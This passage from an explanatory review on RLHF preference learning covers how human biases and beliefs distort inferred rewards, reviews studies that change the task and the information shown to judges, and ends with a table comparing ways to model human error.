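So a learner could agree closely with human judges and share their mistake. The same problem affects Evans and colleagues' use of human judgments as a standard, and they call finding an alternative a priority. It could also weaken methods like Horter and colleagues', which rely on a language model to flag biased answers, if the model predicts too few errors. Liu and colleagues tested language models from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better.

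### Changing the task instead of the model

A designer can also try to reduce the mismatch by getting people to answer as the model assumes they will. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

When people choose between two short clips of a robot at work, a learner has to assume how they choose. They might prefer the clip in which the robot earns more reward, or the one in which it makes better decisions given where it started. These can be different clips, because a robot that starts next to its destination may collect a large reward despite a clumsy move, while one that starts far away may do everything right and still not arrive before the clip ends. If the learner assumes people are judging the reward earned when they are judging the decisions, it will misinterpret their choices.

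In three studies, researchers tried showing people the quantities that the assumed model uses, training them to follow that model, and changing the wording of the question. All three approaches brought people's answers significantly closer to the model. Showing people the quantities isn't a practical solution by itself, because calculating them requires the reward function that the learner is trying to find. Training people and rewording questions don't have this drawback.

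An intervention should change how people turn their preferences into answers without changing the preferences themselves. A table of charges on Ruth's pension form would do this by making it easier for her to act on a preference she already has. But an intervention might also push people towards the answers a researcher expects, much as the rhetoric in Ambuehl and colleagues' video on compound interest raised valuations without teaching people much. Designers therefore need to check whether an intervention improves the inferred reward, not just the fit to the model.

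People's answers also depend on what they think the robot can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar et al., 2025) examines this effect. If a robot can take either a short path along a cliff edge or a long path through a field, someone who thinks it is sure-footed will prefer the short path, while someone who expects it to stumble will prefer the field. A learner that ignores these beliefs may conclude that the second person likes fields.

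In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that people's beliefs about what a system can do affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. In simulations, the trained system often performed worse when the people judging it assumed that it would act perfectly from then on. They also proved a bound on how much worse the final policy can be when people's beliefs about the system differ from an ideal set. Telling people accurately what a system can do takes little effort, and it removes one source of error that the learner would otherwise have to model.

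The main options differ in what they assume and in the data they need:

| Option | What it assumes | What data it needs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality with fixed b | People choose better options more often, with equal care everywhere | Choices only | Takes shared mistakes for wants and misjudges how much easy choices matter |
| A known bias | The designer has named the right bias and knows which behaviour counts as the lapse | Choices in settings where the bias shows | Misses biases that aren't on the list; several may fit |
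| A learned bias | People err in the same way across tasks | Many tasks, with some known rewards or a nearly optimal person | Loses accuracy by approximating the planner |
| Noise that rises with difficulty | Visible features show how often people err | Error rates from tasks with right answers | Becomes certain of a shared error when data are plentiful |
| Limited computation | People follow a sensible procedure and stop early | Choices, plus knowledge of the procedure | Confuses lack of time with lack of interest |
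| Rational expectations | People's beliefs match the real probabilities | Records of actions and what followed | Takes false beliefs for unusual tastes |
| Accurate regret or stated values | People mean what they say and know their own mistakes | Statements about particular choices | Misses mistakes nobody discovers and believes polite or idealised answers |
| A changed task | People can answer as the model assumes without changing what they want | Control over the questions, training or display | Teaches people the expected answer |
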